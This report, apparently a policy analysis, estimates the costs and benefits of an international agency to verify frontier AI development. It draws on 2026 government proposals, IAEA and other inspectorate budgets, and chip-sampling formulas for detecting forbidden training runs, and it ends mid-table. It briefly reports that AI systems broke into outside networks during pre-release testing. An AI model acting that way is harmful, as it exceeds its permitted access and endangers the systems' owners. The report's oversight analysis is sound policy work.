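# Costs and benefits of an international body for verifying advanced AI development

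## What an AI verification body would do, and how its costs and benefits are counted

An international body for verifying advanced AI development is a proposed organisation that would check whether states and companies keep agreed rules on the most capable AI systems, usually called frontier models. No such body exists yet. Politicians who want one often compare it to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material into weapons. Verification means checking compliance rather than taking it on trust. An inspector might run tests on a model, visit a data centre or count the equipment inside it. Proposals give the body various names, and this report uses "the agency" for all of them.

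The agency's budget is probably the easiest cost to estimate, because the IAEA and similar organisations publish theirs. The rules that the agency checks would also cost developers and users something, possibly far more than the inspectors' salaries. Whether the agency would be worth having depends on how these costs compare with the benefit of preventing harm that might never have happened anyway.

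### The proposals before governments

The initiative with the most governments behind it is the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Finnish President Alexander Stubb launched it with Norwegian Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre on 21 September 2026. The signatories want companies to test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks, and they want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also want UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, "enable verification" and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds. Twenty-two leaders signed at the launch, on behalf of twenty states and the European Commission (Finland's president and prime minister both signed). By 20 November, 32 states and the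 Commission had signed, according to a briefing by Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, reported in Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

The Call is non-binding, creates no agency and sets no thresholds. The United States, China, Britain and France were all missing from the first list of signatories, as the Hindustan Times pointed out in *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*. The text doesn't mention the IAEA either; that comparison comes from the two initiators, Stubb and Støre. Anews reported Støre making it. Stubb told Politico, in an interview relayed by DCNews in *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale*, that he would personally prefer an IAEA-like structure inside the UN but wanted to keep the options open, so that nobody rejects the idea merely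 for its UN umbrella. Støre hoped that the G7 and G20 would take the matter up, since they are more focused than the UN. "An IAEA for AI" therefore fairly describes what Stubb and Støre would like, but it overstates what thirty-odd governments have endorsed.

Two meetings in November produced more signatures and promises but did not appoint inspectors. On 9 November the leaders of nine states, among them France, Britain, Japan and Canada, signed a declaration in Paris together with nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists verification among the areas where the signatories want immediate results. They promise a common framework for evaluating models, a standard format for publishing non-sensitive test results, and better sharing of information about incidents. They go no further on institutions than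 "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Two weeks later the French President, Emmanuel Macron, said 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders backed the text, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. The American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta had not signed when BetaKit covered the launch in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

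On 23 November, at a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states for a multilateral framework on AI risk within a year, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). In September he had welcomed the Call, including its idea of an institution that could enable verification, in a statement that WAM carried as *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). His own framework is more modest, since Gill told reporters that it is neither a treaty nor regulation and that countries could use it to build up their own safety institutions. The only large sum discussed at Bridgetown was a target of about $3 billion in initial pledges, which is for a proposed fund to build AI capacity and not for verification. Even for that fund, the closing text names no donors,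 as the Berliner Zeitung reported in *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“*.

Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to carry the framework through. The next dates are an informal meeting of the UN General Assembly on 15 December and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN forum, in May 2027, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*.

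Other designs are competing for the same political attention. Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies* lists those that governments raised at the General Assembly in September: Türkiye wanted a UN convention, Singapore a framework convention, Britain a set of global principles, and Germany and Singapore mandatory testing and incident reporting. The essay argues for copying civil aviation because AI, like flying, is already part of daily life, whereas governments restricted access to nuclear technology from the start. It adds that shared rules have let airlines grow across borders. The choice of model affects cost, because an aviation-style body needs only a modest staff, mostly to write standards and audit how national regulators apply them, while a nuclear-style body sends its own inspectors to the sites.

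Researchers had already proposed versions of the agency. Haydn Belfield proposed an International AI Agency modelled on the IAEA. Robert Trager and co-authors suggested in 2023 that an international body should certify states instead of companies. It would check whether a country's own regulator meets the common standard, and members would refuse imports that rely on AI from uncertified countries. That design keeps the international budget small by leaving most inspections, and their cost, to national regulators. A June 2026 proposal from Uppsala is modelled on the chemical weapons inspectorate. Chemical inspectors routinely visit ordinary commercial plants, so they are arguably a closer model than nuclear inspectors for inspecting privately owned data centres.

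### Why computing hardware is the usual object

Developers need three main inputs to train a frontier model: data, algorithms and computing power. Data and algorithms are information that anyone can copy, so an inspector who finds one copy can't tell from it how many others exist. Finished models pose the same problem. Biometric Update notes that nobody can recall a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) once they leave the developer's control.

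*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 paper by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues, makes the standard case for governing AI through computing power, which comes from physical objects. Inspectors can detect it because the largest training runs need many thousands of specialised chips, housed in buildings with conspicuous power and cooling equipment. Suppliers can withhold it from a particular buyer. The supply chain also depends on very few firms. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines that print their circuits. A verification body can therefore start counting chips when they leave the factory, instead of searching for them around the world.

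Hardware is also easy to quantify. Suppose a site holds 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second. In 100 days, or about 8.6 million seconds, the site can perform at most about 8.6 × 10²⁵ operations. If states had agreed to cap the computation used in a single training run, an inspector with an accurate chip count could rule out some breaches without seeing the model.

The method has gaps. A chip count shows the most computation a site could have done, but the same chips could have been used to train a new model, answer customers' questions or forecast the weather. To tell these uses apart, inspectors need logs, measurements or access to the software. Better algorithms also let developers reach a given capability with less computation, so a fixed limit on computation allows more capable models every year. Chips sold before a register existed may be hard to trace.

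### Three mandates

The cost of verification depends on the job that states give the agency. Three versions of that job cover most of the range, and each includes the one before.

Under the testing mandate, the agency tests models and receives reports from developers and states. It needs skilled evaluators, computing time and secure access to the models, but it doesn't have to locate chips. The Call's first two demands come closest to this mandate. According to Biometric Update, the recent cases of AI systems breaking into outside networks all occurred during testing, before the systems reached customers. An agency that first saw a model just before its release would have been too late in every case, so a testing mandate has to cover models that are still inside the laboratory.

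The inspection mandate adds accounts of AI chips and inspections of data centres that a state has declared. This resembles the IAEA's safeguards, its system of accounts, inspections and monitoring for nuclear material. A government or company declares what it has, and inspectors check whether the declaration is true.

Under the limits mandate, the agency would also verify a ceiling or a halt on training, so it would have to search for hidden sites. That search is open-ended, unlike confirming that a known building contains what its owner declared, and it relies on intelligence, satellite images and electricity records. DCNews reported that the Call does not ask for a slowdown, so a limits mandate goes beyond anything its signatories have endorsed. Some of the demand comes from inside the industry. According to Regroup Playbook, nearly 1,400 employees of leading AI laboratories signed an open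 letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support the tools needed to deliberately pace automated AI development.

### Three kinds of cost

The running cost is what the agency itself spends each year on staff, computing, equipment, travel and administration. Member states would normally cover it through assessed contributions, the shares of the budget that each is obliged to pay. Adding these contributions to the running cost would therefore count the same money twice.

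Compliance cost is what developers, data-centre owners and states spend on verification, including staff to prepare reports and escort inspectors, logging equipment, and precautions to protect trade secrets. It is counted as the change from what they would spend without the agency. Businesses already pay more because AI standards differ from country to country, according to an International Chamber of Commerce report that Regroup Playbook cites. Some developers might save money if one international test replaced several national ones, but they would pay more if it were added to the existing tests.

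The delay cost is the value of AI benefits that arrive later, or never, because of the rules being verified. A small example occurred in June 2026, when the US government directed Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. The company could not verify nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all users for 18 days, Biometric Update reports. Any benefits users lost as a result are a delay cost. Better checking can reduce this cost, since a reliable way to verify nationality would have spared most of them the interruption.

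The delay and much of the benefit come from the rule rather than from the agency that checks it. An analyst who counts the disasters that a training ceiling prevents as a benefit of the agency also has to count the ceiling's costs as costs of the agency.

### The basic sum

With the costs separated, the yearly calculation is short:

net benefit = (*p* × *L* × *r*) − (*R* + *C* + *D*)

Here *p* is the yearly probability of the harm without the agency, and *L* is the monetary loss if the harm occurs. If people die, economists usually convert deaths into money with the value of a statistical life, which is the amount a government uses to value a small reduction in many people's risk of death, divided by the number of deaths avoided. The risk reduction, *r*, is the fraction of expected harm that the agency's existence removes, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). *R*, *C* and *D* are the year's running,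 compliance and delay costs. If there are several kinds of harm, one calculates *p* × *L* × *r* for each and adds the results, because the agency may be good at preventing one kind and useless against another.

The awkward term is *r*. Nobody has watched an AI verification agency at work, and the record of nuclear and chemical inspection is only indirect evidence. Break-even analysis gets around some of this. Set the net benefit to zero and solve for the risk reduction:

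*r*\* = (*R* + *C* + *D*) / (*p* × *L*)

This is the smallest risk reduction at which the agency's benefits cover its costs. Judging whether a reduction of that size is plausible is easier than estimating the actual reduction.

In a hypothetical case, an AI disaster has a 1-in-200 chance of happening each year and would cost $2 trillion, so the expected loss is $10 billion a year. An inspection agency would cost $0.4 billion a year to run, and would impose $0.8 billion in compliance costs and $0.3 billion in delay costs, for a total of $1.5 billion a year. It would break even by reducing the risk by 15%. If it reduced the risk by 25%, the net benefit would be $1 billion a year.

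If the chance of disaster is 1 in 2,000 instead of 1 in 200, the expected loss falls to $1 billion, the break-even figure rises to 150%, and not even a perfect agency could justify its cost. If the chance stays at 1 in 200 but states choose a limits mandate with total costs of $30 billion, nearly all of it from delay, the break-even figure is 300%. The yearly chance of disaster would then have to exceed 1.5% before a perfect agency paid off. In both variations, the result depends mainly on how likely the disaster is and how much the rules hold back development, and the running cost hardly matters.

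Neither the Call nor the Paris Declaration gives a figure for any of these terms. The estimates have to be pieced together from existing inspectorates' budgets, the size of the inspection task, spending on AI testing, recorded incidents and economic models of catastrophe.

Some checking will happen with or without the agency. The companies that signed in Paris have already promised to support independent evaluation where appropriate, and Regroup Playbook reports that frontier laboratories have begun giving outside evaluators staff-level access. This bears directly on *r*, because the agency can claim credit only for what it adds.

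Membership matters even more. As a rough approximation that ignores deterrence, *r* is the product of three fractions: the share of expected harm that comes from developers the agency monitors, the chance that it detects the danger in time, and the chance that somebody acts on the finding. If the second and third are 60% and 50%, and the members' developers account for 90% of the expected harm, the agency removes 27% of that harm, which exceeds the 15% threshold in the invented case. If they account for only 20%, it removes 6% and falls short, even with equally competent inspectors. Most leading developers are in the United States or China, and after the Bridgetown summit the Berliner Zeitung found no evidence of a commitment from either government.

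## The budgets of the IAEA and other international bodies

The AI verification body has no spending records, so the usual way to estimate its cost is to look at what organisations with similar jobs spend. This method, called estimation by analogy, is quick and avoids guessing the price of inspection equipment that doesn't exist yet. But it works only if the jobs are alike and the other organisation's budget is large enough for its job.

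### Twenty bodies and six functions

Justin Curl's *A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization* (2024) reviewed the budgets of 20 international organisations to estimate what an AI body would cost. The budgets range from about $10 million a year for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which relies on volunteer scientists, to the $3 billion that member states spend each year on the International Space Station. Because this range is too wide to be a useful estimate, Curl sorted the organisations by function and estimated the cost of an AI body for each function. Building scientific consensus would cost about $5–50 million a year, while political coordination and enforcing standards would each cost $50–500 million. Managing systemic risks and responding to crises would cost $100 million–1 billion, and joint research and sharing AI's benefits would each cost $1–10 billion.

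Verification falls under enforcing standards, for which the IAEA is the most cited example. The top of that category's cost range is ten times the bottom, and Curl doesn't separate visits to declared sites from searches for undeclared ones. A testing mandate would probably fall towards the lower end, and a limits mandate could exceed the upper one. Still, the width of the range matters less than it seems. In the previous section's hypothetical case, with an expected loss of $10 billion a year and $1.1 billion in compliance and delay costs, raising the running cost from $50 million to $500 million increases the break-even risk reduction from 11.5% to 16%.

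Curl doubts that money is the main obstacle. Only a few countries build nuclear weapons, whereas many companies, research groups and governments develop AI models. Inspectors could concentrate on the 40 or so best-resourced companies, but he worries that this would protect those companies from new competitors. Inspectors could also concentrate on hardware, but American, Dutch and Japanese firms dominate the supply chain, and a government that can already set standards and write export controls with a few allies has little reason to give that power to an international body.

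He wrote in October 2024, before the 2026 cases of AI systems breaking into outside networks and before the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, which drew more government support than he had reason to expect. His price range has probably held up better than his account of the politics, because it depends on the budgets of existing bodies, and the IAEA's budget has hardly changed.

### What the IAEA spends on verification

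*The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) puts the IAEA's regular budget for 2026 at €442.1 million, nearly all of it from assessed contributions. Only part of this pays for anything like AI verification, because the IAEA also supports nuclear power, cancer treatment, farming, reactor safety and projects in developing countries. Nuclear verification, the programme that includes safeguards, gets €171.4 million, or 39% of the operating budget. Using the whole regular budget as the cost of inspection would therefore overstate that cost by a factor of about 2.6.

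But €171.4 million is too low for a standalone body. The IAEA lists another €40.2 million of verification work for 2026 that its regular budget doesn't cover, plus €11.1 million of capital spending, and it has to ask governments and other donors for both. With the €1 million of verification capital that the regular budget does cover, the total is €223.7 million. Nearly a quarter of that total depends on voluntary contributions. So does more than nine-tenths of the capital spending, which would be a bad arrangement for an AI agency whose computing equipment went out of date every few years.

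The IAEA also spends €94.6 million on policy, management and administration for the whole organisation. Verification accounts for half of the rest of the operating budget, so a simple split assigns it half of this overhead, or about €47 million. That brings the full cost of nuclear verification to around €271 million a year, 58% more than the headline figure. This estimate is rough, because donors may not pay for everything on the IAEA's list, and a small organisation might need proportionately more administration than a department of a large one.

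What does the money buy? In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards for 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field, at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations. Dividing the €171.4 million by these counts gives about €132,000 per location and €57,000 per field activity. On the fuller figure of €271 million, the averages are €209,000 and €90,000. Inspectors spent more than 14,000 calendar days at these places in 2023, according to Nuclear Engineering International, so a day in the field comes to about €12,000 on the narrower budget. (The budget is for 2026 and the counts are for earlier years. They are also minimums, so the true averages are a little lower.)

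An inspector's travel and time on site explain only a small part of the €57,000 average cost of a field activity. Travel accounts for 4% of the IAEA's operating budget and staff for 74%. Staff also plan each visit, maintain the instruments, analyse samples and compare the results with everything else the IAEA knows about the country. Adding or cancelling one visit therefore changes total spending by less than the average cost.

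For the same reason, multiplying €132,000 by the number of data centres would underestimate the budget. For 100 sites, it gives about €13 million a year, far below the bottom of Curl's range. The IAEA spreads the cost of its laboratories, software and specialists over 1,300 locations, while an agency with 100 sites would need many of the same functions for far fewer sites.

The number of inspectors is less certain. John Tilemann, a former Australian diplomat at the IAEA, and John Carlson, a former head of Australia's safeguards office, put it at "some 800" in *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources*, a September 2026 opinion article in The Korea Times. If 800 people split 14,000 days in the field, each would spend fewer than 18 days a year there. That seems low for a full-time inspector, so the figure may well include the analysts, technicians and managers who support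 inspections. An AI agency would need such people too, and its budget would have to cover them.

### The extra cost of watching Iran

Closely monitoring one distrusted country can cost far more than monitoring an average one. In July 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions, and governments gave the IAEA the job of checking that it kept them. That August, Kopycinski (2015) reported in *UN Atomic Energy Watchdog Will Need More Than $10 Million a Year* that this would require more than $10 million a year in additional spending. The IAEA's current verification budget averages about €0.9 million per state, so monitoring Iran's commitments would add roughly ten times what the agency spends on an average state.

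The Iran example suggests that verification need not cost billions, but it understates what a new AI agency would cost. In 2015 the IAEA already had trained inspectors, laboratories, seals, cameras and decades of dealings with Iran, so it only had to pay for expanding its existing work. An AI agency would have to build that base before it could add new tasks at marginal cost.

Spending figures also don't show how the risk changes when inspections stop. The IAEA (2026) stopped all field verification in Iran in February because of the military conflict. By early June it had managed one routine inspection, at the Bushehr power plant. Director General Rafael Grossi told the IAEA's Board that inspectors had been unable to verify 440 kg of highly enriched uranium since June 2025. Fewer inspections may have saved some money on travel, but the danger that inspectors were there to rule out had grown.

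### Chemical inspectors and a network of sensors

Two other bodies do comparable work. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks that states don't make or keep chemical weapons. Its inspectors oversaw the destruction of declared stockpiles, which finished in 2023, and they also visit commercial chemical plants. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) looks for nuclear explosions. Its treaty has not entered into force, so a preparatory commission runs the monitoring system. The planned system has 337 facilities worldwide, most of them stations that detect shock waves in the ground, sea and air or sample the air for radioactive particles.

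| Body | What it checks | Yearly budget | Period | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA, all work | Nuclear verification, plus safety, development and other programmes | €442.1 million regular budget; €759 million including technical cooperation and activities still seeking donors | 2026 | About 2,500 |
| IAEA, verification only | That states don't divert nuclear material to weapons | €171.4 million regular operating budget; about €224 million including capital and activities still seeking donors | 2026 | Some 800 inspectors, according to the Korea Times article |
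| OPCW | That states don't make or keep chemical weapons | About €80 million | Mid-2020s | About 500 |
| CTBTO preparatory commission | Whether anyone has set off a nuclear explosion | About $130 million | Mid-2020s | About 300 |

The OPCW and CTBTO entries are round figures that show scale, while the IAEA figures come from a line-by-line budget. The exchange rate can also confuse readers, because the IAEA's accounts treat one euro as one dollar for convenience.

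The comparison suggests that an inspection mandate might cost between $90 million a year (the OPCW's budget) and a little over $300 million (the IAEA's verification work with its share of overhead), before any adjustment for what is different about AI. Much of the CTBTO's work is installing, maintaining and reading instruments, without visiting inspectors, so it is the better guide to an agency that relied on monitoring devices inside data centres. Its budget is larger than the OPCW's even though it has fewer staff, so replacing visits with sensors would not necessarily make verification cheap.

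None of the three is a model for the hardest part of a limits mandate, which is finding hidden data centres, because nobody has tried to do that for an international body. The CTBTO comes closest in one respect, because it looks for events that a state would want to conceal. But it can detect nuclear explosions from seismic waves that travel thousands of kilometres, which a training run doesn't produce.

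### Why budgets understate the job

An organisation's budget is what its members agreed to pay, which might be much less than the job requires. If so, a cost estimate for an AI verification body based on that budget would also be too low.

In the 1980s a group of large Western contributors began pressing UN bodies to accept "zero real growth", meaning that budgets could rise with prices but no faster. Tilemann and Carlson describe how this later became the stricter "zero nominal growth", under which the sum stays the same and inflation reduces its value. Trevor Findlay (2016), in *What Price Nuclear Governance?*, found that the IAEA had been held to zero real growth for most of the previous thirty years while membership, facilities and requests for help kept increasing.

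Findlay calls the IAEA an "indisputable bargain". He credits its budget limits with keeping it compact and making it set priorities, but concludes that over the long run they damaged its buildings and equipment, its staffing and its ability to adopt modern tools. To fill gaps, the IAEA relied on voluntary contributions and on experts lent by member states, which distorted its planning. Borrowed experts make it especially hard to estimate the cost of an AI verification body from the IAEA's regular budget, because their home governments may be paying them, which leaves part of the cost out of that budget.

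The IAEA's budget has since become tighter. *The Agency's Budget Update for 2025* (2024) added 2.2% for rising prices, but the agency still had to absorb about €4.8 million a year in higher energy bills and was already cutting posts. It proposed increases of 3.8% a year for 2026 and 2027, only to keep up with prices, but member states froze the budget, which took €51 million out of the two-year plan. The G-77 (2026), which represents developing countries, noted in February that the draft update for 2027 kept the freeze. If prices rise at the rate in the IAEA's formula, the budget will buy about 7% less in 2027 than in 2025.

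The IAEA has also put off some costs. At the end of 2023, it owed €409 million in future health insurance for retired staff, almost a full year's regular budget, and had set nothing aside for it. An estimate based only on the annual budget would leave this out.

Some of the unfunded items may not be genuine needs, since an organisation that wants a larger budget has a reason to write a long list. Findlay says it is almost impossible to compare the IAEA's efficiency with that of other bodies, because no other body has its mandate. A modest correction is therefore sensible. The €271 million figure already includes the unfunded verification work, and adding the 7% being lost to inflation brings it to about €290 million, well inside Curl's range. The budget freeze makes the IAEA a somewhat misleading guide to costs, but it doesn't change their order of magnitude.

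### When the money arrives late

Even with an adequate budget, the IAEA can run short of cash if its members pay late. Payment is due within thirty days of the IAEA's request or on the first day of the financial year, whichever is later. In 2023 late payments caused what the IAEA called "unprecedented liquidity challenges". The problem eased in 2024 when members paid up, but it later returned. Tilemann and Carlson report that in June 2026 Grossi warned that the IAEA would be unable to meet its legal obligations unless it received significant payments soon.

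The two authors blame the United States and China, which together account for 45% of the IAEA's budget and have increasingly failed to pay on time. Members owe €439 million in assessed contributions for 2026, so the "roughly $250 million" that the article gives after the 45% can't be the IAEA's whole annual budget, although the newspaper's own summary describes it that way. It is closer to the two countries' combined share, since 45% of €439 million is about €198 million.

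Without that share, the IAEA could not cover its annual payroll. If neither country paid for a year, the other members' contributions would total about €241 million, while salaries and benefits cost €324 million. That would pay the staff for roughly nine months and leave nothing for travel, equipment or electricity. A late payment is less serious than a missing one, but managers who don't know whether the money will arrive still have to postpone inspections and hiring.

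Other international bodies face similar funding problems. The United States and China also account for 42% of the UN's regular budget, according to GZERO Media's *The UN's "major donor syndrome"* (2026). On 1 July the UN's controller told reporters that the organisation had cash only until the end of August. At the time, the United States owed about $2 billion, including debts from past years, and China owed about $430 million, according to The Straits Times' *UN, strapped for cash, warns time running out to make payments* (2026). Andrea Stricker's *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies*, published in October 2026, notes that two leading nonproliferation agencies faced limits on US funding even though the State Department had identified them as directly advancing American national security.

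This complicates Curl's distinction between money and political will. Governments can approve an agency and its budget, then slow its work by paying late, without voting against an inspection. The problem would be worse for an AI agency, since its most important inspections would probably be in the two countries that pay the most.

### Who would pay

Assessed contributions are still the most dependable source of money for a body that has to do things its members dislike. The IAEA sets them by adjusting the UN's scale for differences in membership. Under its *Scale of Assessment of Member States' Contributions towards the Regular Budget* (2025), the largest payer has a base rate of 25%, compared with 22% at the UN.

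The IAEA calculates states' contributions to safeguards separately, because it used to "shield" many developing countries from part of the cost. Findlay objected in 2016 that shielding let China in particular pay too little. The IAEA has been phasing it out since 2006. Of the three groups of states it still classes as shielded, two now pay their full base rate and the third pays 88% of it. This discount, meant to help poorer countries, has taken decades to phase out, which is a reason to be careful about offering discounts when founding a new body.

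Curl would tie payments to how much a member benefits. The International Maritime Organization charges states by the tonnage of their merchant fleets, and the World Trade Organization by their share of trade. The obvious equivalent for AI is to charge by the number of advanced chips in a country. States that gave inspectors the most work would then pay the most, but they would also save money by declaring fewer chips, and inspectors need accurate declarations above all. A formula based on national income avoids that incentive, even if it fits the workload less well.

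Penalties for not paying also have limits. A state that falls more than two years behind loses its vote in the IAEA's governing bodies. Tilemann and Carlson think this has deterred long defaults, but it doesn't address shorter delays, such as a payment that is eleven months late. Curl suggests that an AI body could withhold benefits such as scientific reports, model evaluations or computing resources. Withholding inspections would hardly work as a penalty, because a state with something to hide would welcome it.

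Voluntary contributions are easier to obtain but also easier to withdraw. The World Health Organization gets over 75% of its budget this way, and Curl mentions that some observers suspect it was slow to declare the coronavirus pandemic an emergency because it feared losing Chinese money. He proposes that an AI body should be able to perform its core functions without any voluntary contributions, which the IAEA's verification programme could not do today.

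The agency could also charge the companies it audits. Curl counts about 45 companies with the resources to build their own foundation models (large general-purpose models that others adapt). At roughly $200,000 an audit, they would bring in $9 million a year, which he rounds to $10 million. That is 18% of the cost of the cheapest agency in his range and under 2% of the cost of the most expensive. Companies could afford more. According to Curl, listed American companies spend an average of $2.2 million on complying with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a law on financial reporting. The same sum from each of the 45 companies would raise $99 million. Member states would have to make the audits compulsory, because otherwise the companies with the most to hide could decline. Like assessed contributions, the fees would fund the agency's running cost rather than add to it.

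A more ambitious idea is for an AI developer to pay for founding the body. In June 2026, *An IAEA for AI* (2026), an open letter to Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of the Anthropic Institute, asked Anthropic for about $1 billion to seed an independent treaty body. The letter was drafted with Anthropic's model, Claude. The body's first task would be to commission the verification methods that it later used. This need is real, and the IAEA comparison leaves it out, since nuclear inspectors already have working methods. At $300 million a year, the gift would last a little over three years. As an endowment with a 4% return, it would yield $40 million a year, less than Curl's minimum for enforcing standards.

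The obvious objection is that AI companies would be funding their own regulator. The letter raises it too, citing long-standing concern about the Gates Foundation's influence as a top funder of the World Health Organization, even though the foundation isn't subject to the WHO's rules. To address this, the proposal would hold Anthropic's money in escrow until a set number of other contributors joined, and would require contributions from every company that wanted recognition as a legitimate frontier developer.

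That would stop one company from dominating, but the industry would still be paying, and developers have a common interest in lenient inspectors. A compulsory contribution could also keep out smaller competitors, an effect Curl worries that rules for the largest companies would have. The risk of leniency is smaller if the gift is irrevocable and covers only the start-up costs, with assessed contributions paying for inspections from then on. Curl also describes a proposal by the legal scholar Kristina Daugirdas to require a minimum number of donors and cap each donor's share. With a cap of 20%, Anthropic's $1 billion could go ahead only after others had put in $4 billion, so a smaller gift would probably be easier to match.

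## How many inspections and chip checks verification would take

Existing budgets show what governments have been willing to pay for other kinds of inspection. Another way to estimate the cost is to count the chips inspectors would have to examine and the buildings they would have to visit, then calculate how many inspectors that would take.

The most direct attempt at an estimate is *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), by Mauricio Baker of Stanford University. Baker compared AI inspections with the IAEA's by the number of inspections a year, the number of items examined relative to world output, and the output lost while inspections interrupt work. He concluded that the direct costs for AI would be lower than for nuclear inspection or, at worst, less than ten times larger. He called the calculations "extremely rough" and warned readers not to treat them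 as robust predictions.

His argument relies on random sampling. A large training run uses thousands of chips, and inspectors only have to find one of them.

### What a chip check involves

Baker adapted the method from Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Shavit proposed that, at random moments, software built into AI chips would save a fingerprint of whatever part of a model was in the chip's memory. An inspector would later choose a chip by serial number, confirm that its declared owner still had it, read the fingerprints and look for signs of tampering. The inspector could travel to the data centre, or the owner could send the server to a neutral site, which may suit developers who don't want inspectors in their buildings.

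Shavit guessed that one inspector could check at least 1,000 chips a year. That estimate doesn't include the owner's work in producing training records that explain each fingerprint, or the work of testing whether those records are genuine. The test has to use less computing power than the original training run, which rules out repeating the whole run. Shavit treated designing such a test as an open research problem.

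### The sampling formula

Suppose there are *N* AI chips in the world and a forbidden training run uses *M* of them. A chip picked at random has a probability of *M*/*N* of belonging to the run. If inspectors pick *k* chips independently, the probability that they miss the run every time is (1 − *M*/*N*)^*k*. To have a chance *p* of catching it, they need

(1 − *M*/*N*)^*k* ≤ 1 − *p*

(In this section *p* is the chance of detection, rather than the yearly probability of harm.) Taking logarithms and solving for *k* gives the size of one round of checks. With *F* rounds a year, the total is Baker's formula:

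chips to examine = *F* × log(1 − *p*) / log(1 − *M*/*N*)

The formula assumes inspectors can pick the same chip twice, so it slightly overstates the number of checks needed. When *M* is a small share of *N* and the target probability is 90%, that number is about 2.3 × *F* × *N*/*M*. Raising the target from 90% to 99% doubles it.

Baker assumed that a serious violation needs between 10,000 and 100,000 chips for a year, and that inspectors want a 90% chance of detecting it. He set *N*, the total number of chips, at 2.5 billion, far above any real count, to see whether the method would still work if chip production grew enormously. Inspectors would have to examine about 580,000 chips a year to detect a violation using 10,000 chips, and 58,000 to detect one using 100,000.

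For comparison, Baker noted that the IAEA checks about 25,000 seals a year and estimated that it examines another 140,000 items when it takes inventories at nuclear facilities. The AI workload would therefore be between about a third and three and a half times as large as the IAEA's. Baker divided both workloads by world output. At $1,000 each, 2.5 billion chips would cost $2.5 trillion, roughly what the world spent on research and development. He argued that doubling the number of chips again would require the economy to roughly double, so the burden relative to output would stay about the same.

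That argument holds only near his extreme starting point. The world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. The world economy grew far more slowly. For the next few years, the absolute number of checks is a better guide than the ratio.

Baker's estimate of lost output is also easy to reproduce. Nuclear energy sales were about 0.4% of world output. If the average facility loses two days of production a year to inspections, the loss is 0.4% × 2/365, or 0.002% of world output. For AI, he assumed that each check takes 100 chips out of use for a day and that AI chips produce all world output. Catching a 10,000-chip violation means examining 0.023% of all chips, so the loss is 0.023% × 100/365, or 0.006% of world output, three times the nuclear figure. This result doesn't depend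 on *N*, because the number of checks rises in proportion to the number of chips.

A loss of 0.006% is $6 billion for every $100 trillion of world output, much more than the running cost of any of the bodies in the previous section. But if AI chips produced 2% of world output instead of all of it, the loss would be $120 million. Baker assumed that inspectors could monitor chip plants without stopping production, and noted that costs could be much higher if they couldn't.

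### The same sum with a 2026 chip count

Estimates of the real number of chips are now good enough to replace Baker's figure of 2.5 billion. Epoch AI's June 2026 data insight *Largest AI Data Center* gives 20.2 million "H100-equivalents" sold through 2025. One H100-equivalent is the peak computing power of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. With *N* at 20 million, catching a 10,000-chip violation would take about 4,600 checks a year, or five inspectors at Shavit's rate of 1,000 checks each a year. Catching a 100,000-chip violation would take about 460 checks, or one inspector for half the year.

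These numbers are already somewhat out of date. The computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. At that pace, the total would pass 50 million by the end of 2026 and the two figures would rise to about 11,500 and 1,150, which is still a small workload.

The calculation uses H100-equivalents, but inspectors examine physical chips. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates add up to about 11 million physical chips sold from 2022 to late 2024, many of them much weaker than an H100. Newer chips are stronger. The roughly 800,000 Google chips that Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026 had the computing power of 2 million H100s, so a violator could get 10,000 H100-equivalents from 4,000 of them. Inspectors could correct for this by making a chip's chance of selection proportional to its computing power. The formula would still hold,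 with *M*/*N* as the violator's share of the world's AI computing power.

Sampling in proportion also deals with a political problem, because the United States and China would each have a 90% chance of detecting a 10,000-chip violation in the other country without demanding extra checks there. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, so about 3,300 of the 4,600 checks would take place in the United States and 460 in China. Calculating the number of checks needed for each country separately gives the same figures.

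### Why Shavit's estimate is fifty times larger

Shavit used nearly the same method and got 232,000 checks a year, which would need 232 inspectors. He compared this with the 280 active inspectors the IAEA had in 2021. (That is far below the "some 800" in The Korea Times, which supports the suspicion that the larger figure includes support staff.)

Nearly all of the difference between Shavit's and Baker's results comes from the size of the violation each wanted to detect. Shavit wanted to detect a run of about 10²⁵ operations among 10 million future chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Such a run needs only about 106 of those chips for a year, whereas the smaller violation Baker considered needs 10,000.

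| Forbidden run | Chips in the world | Full samples a year | Checks a year | Inspectors, at 1,000 checks each |
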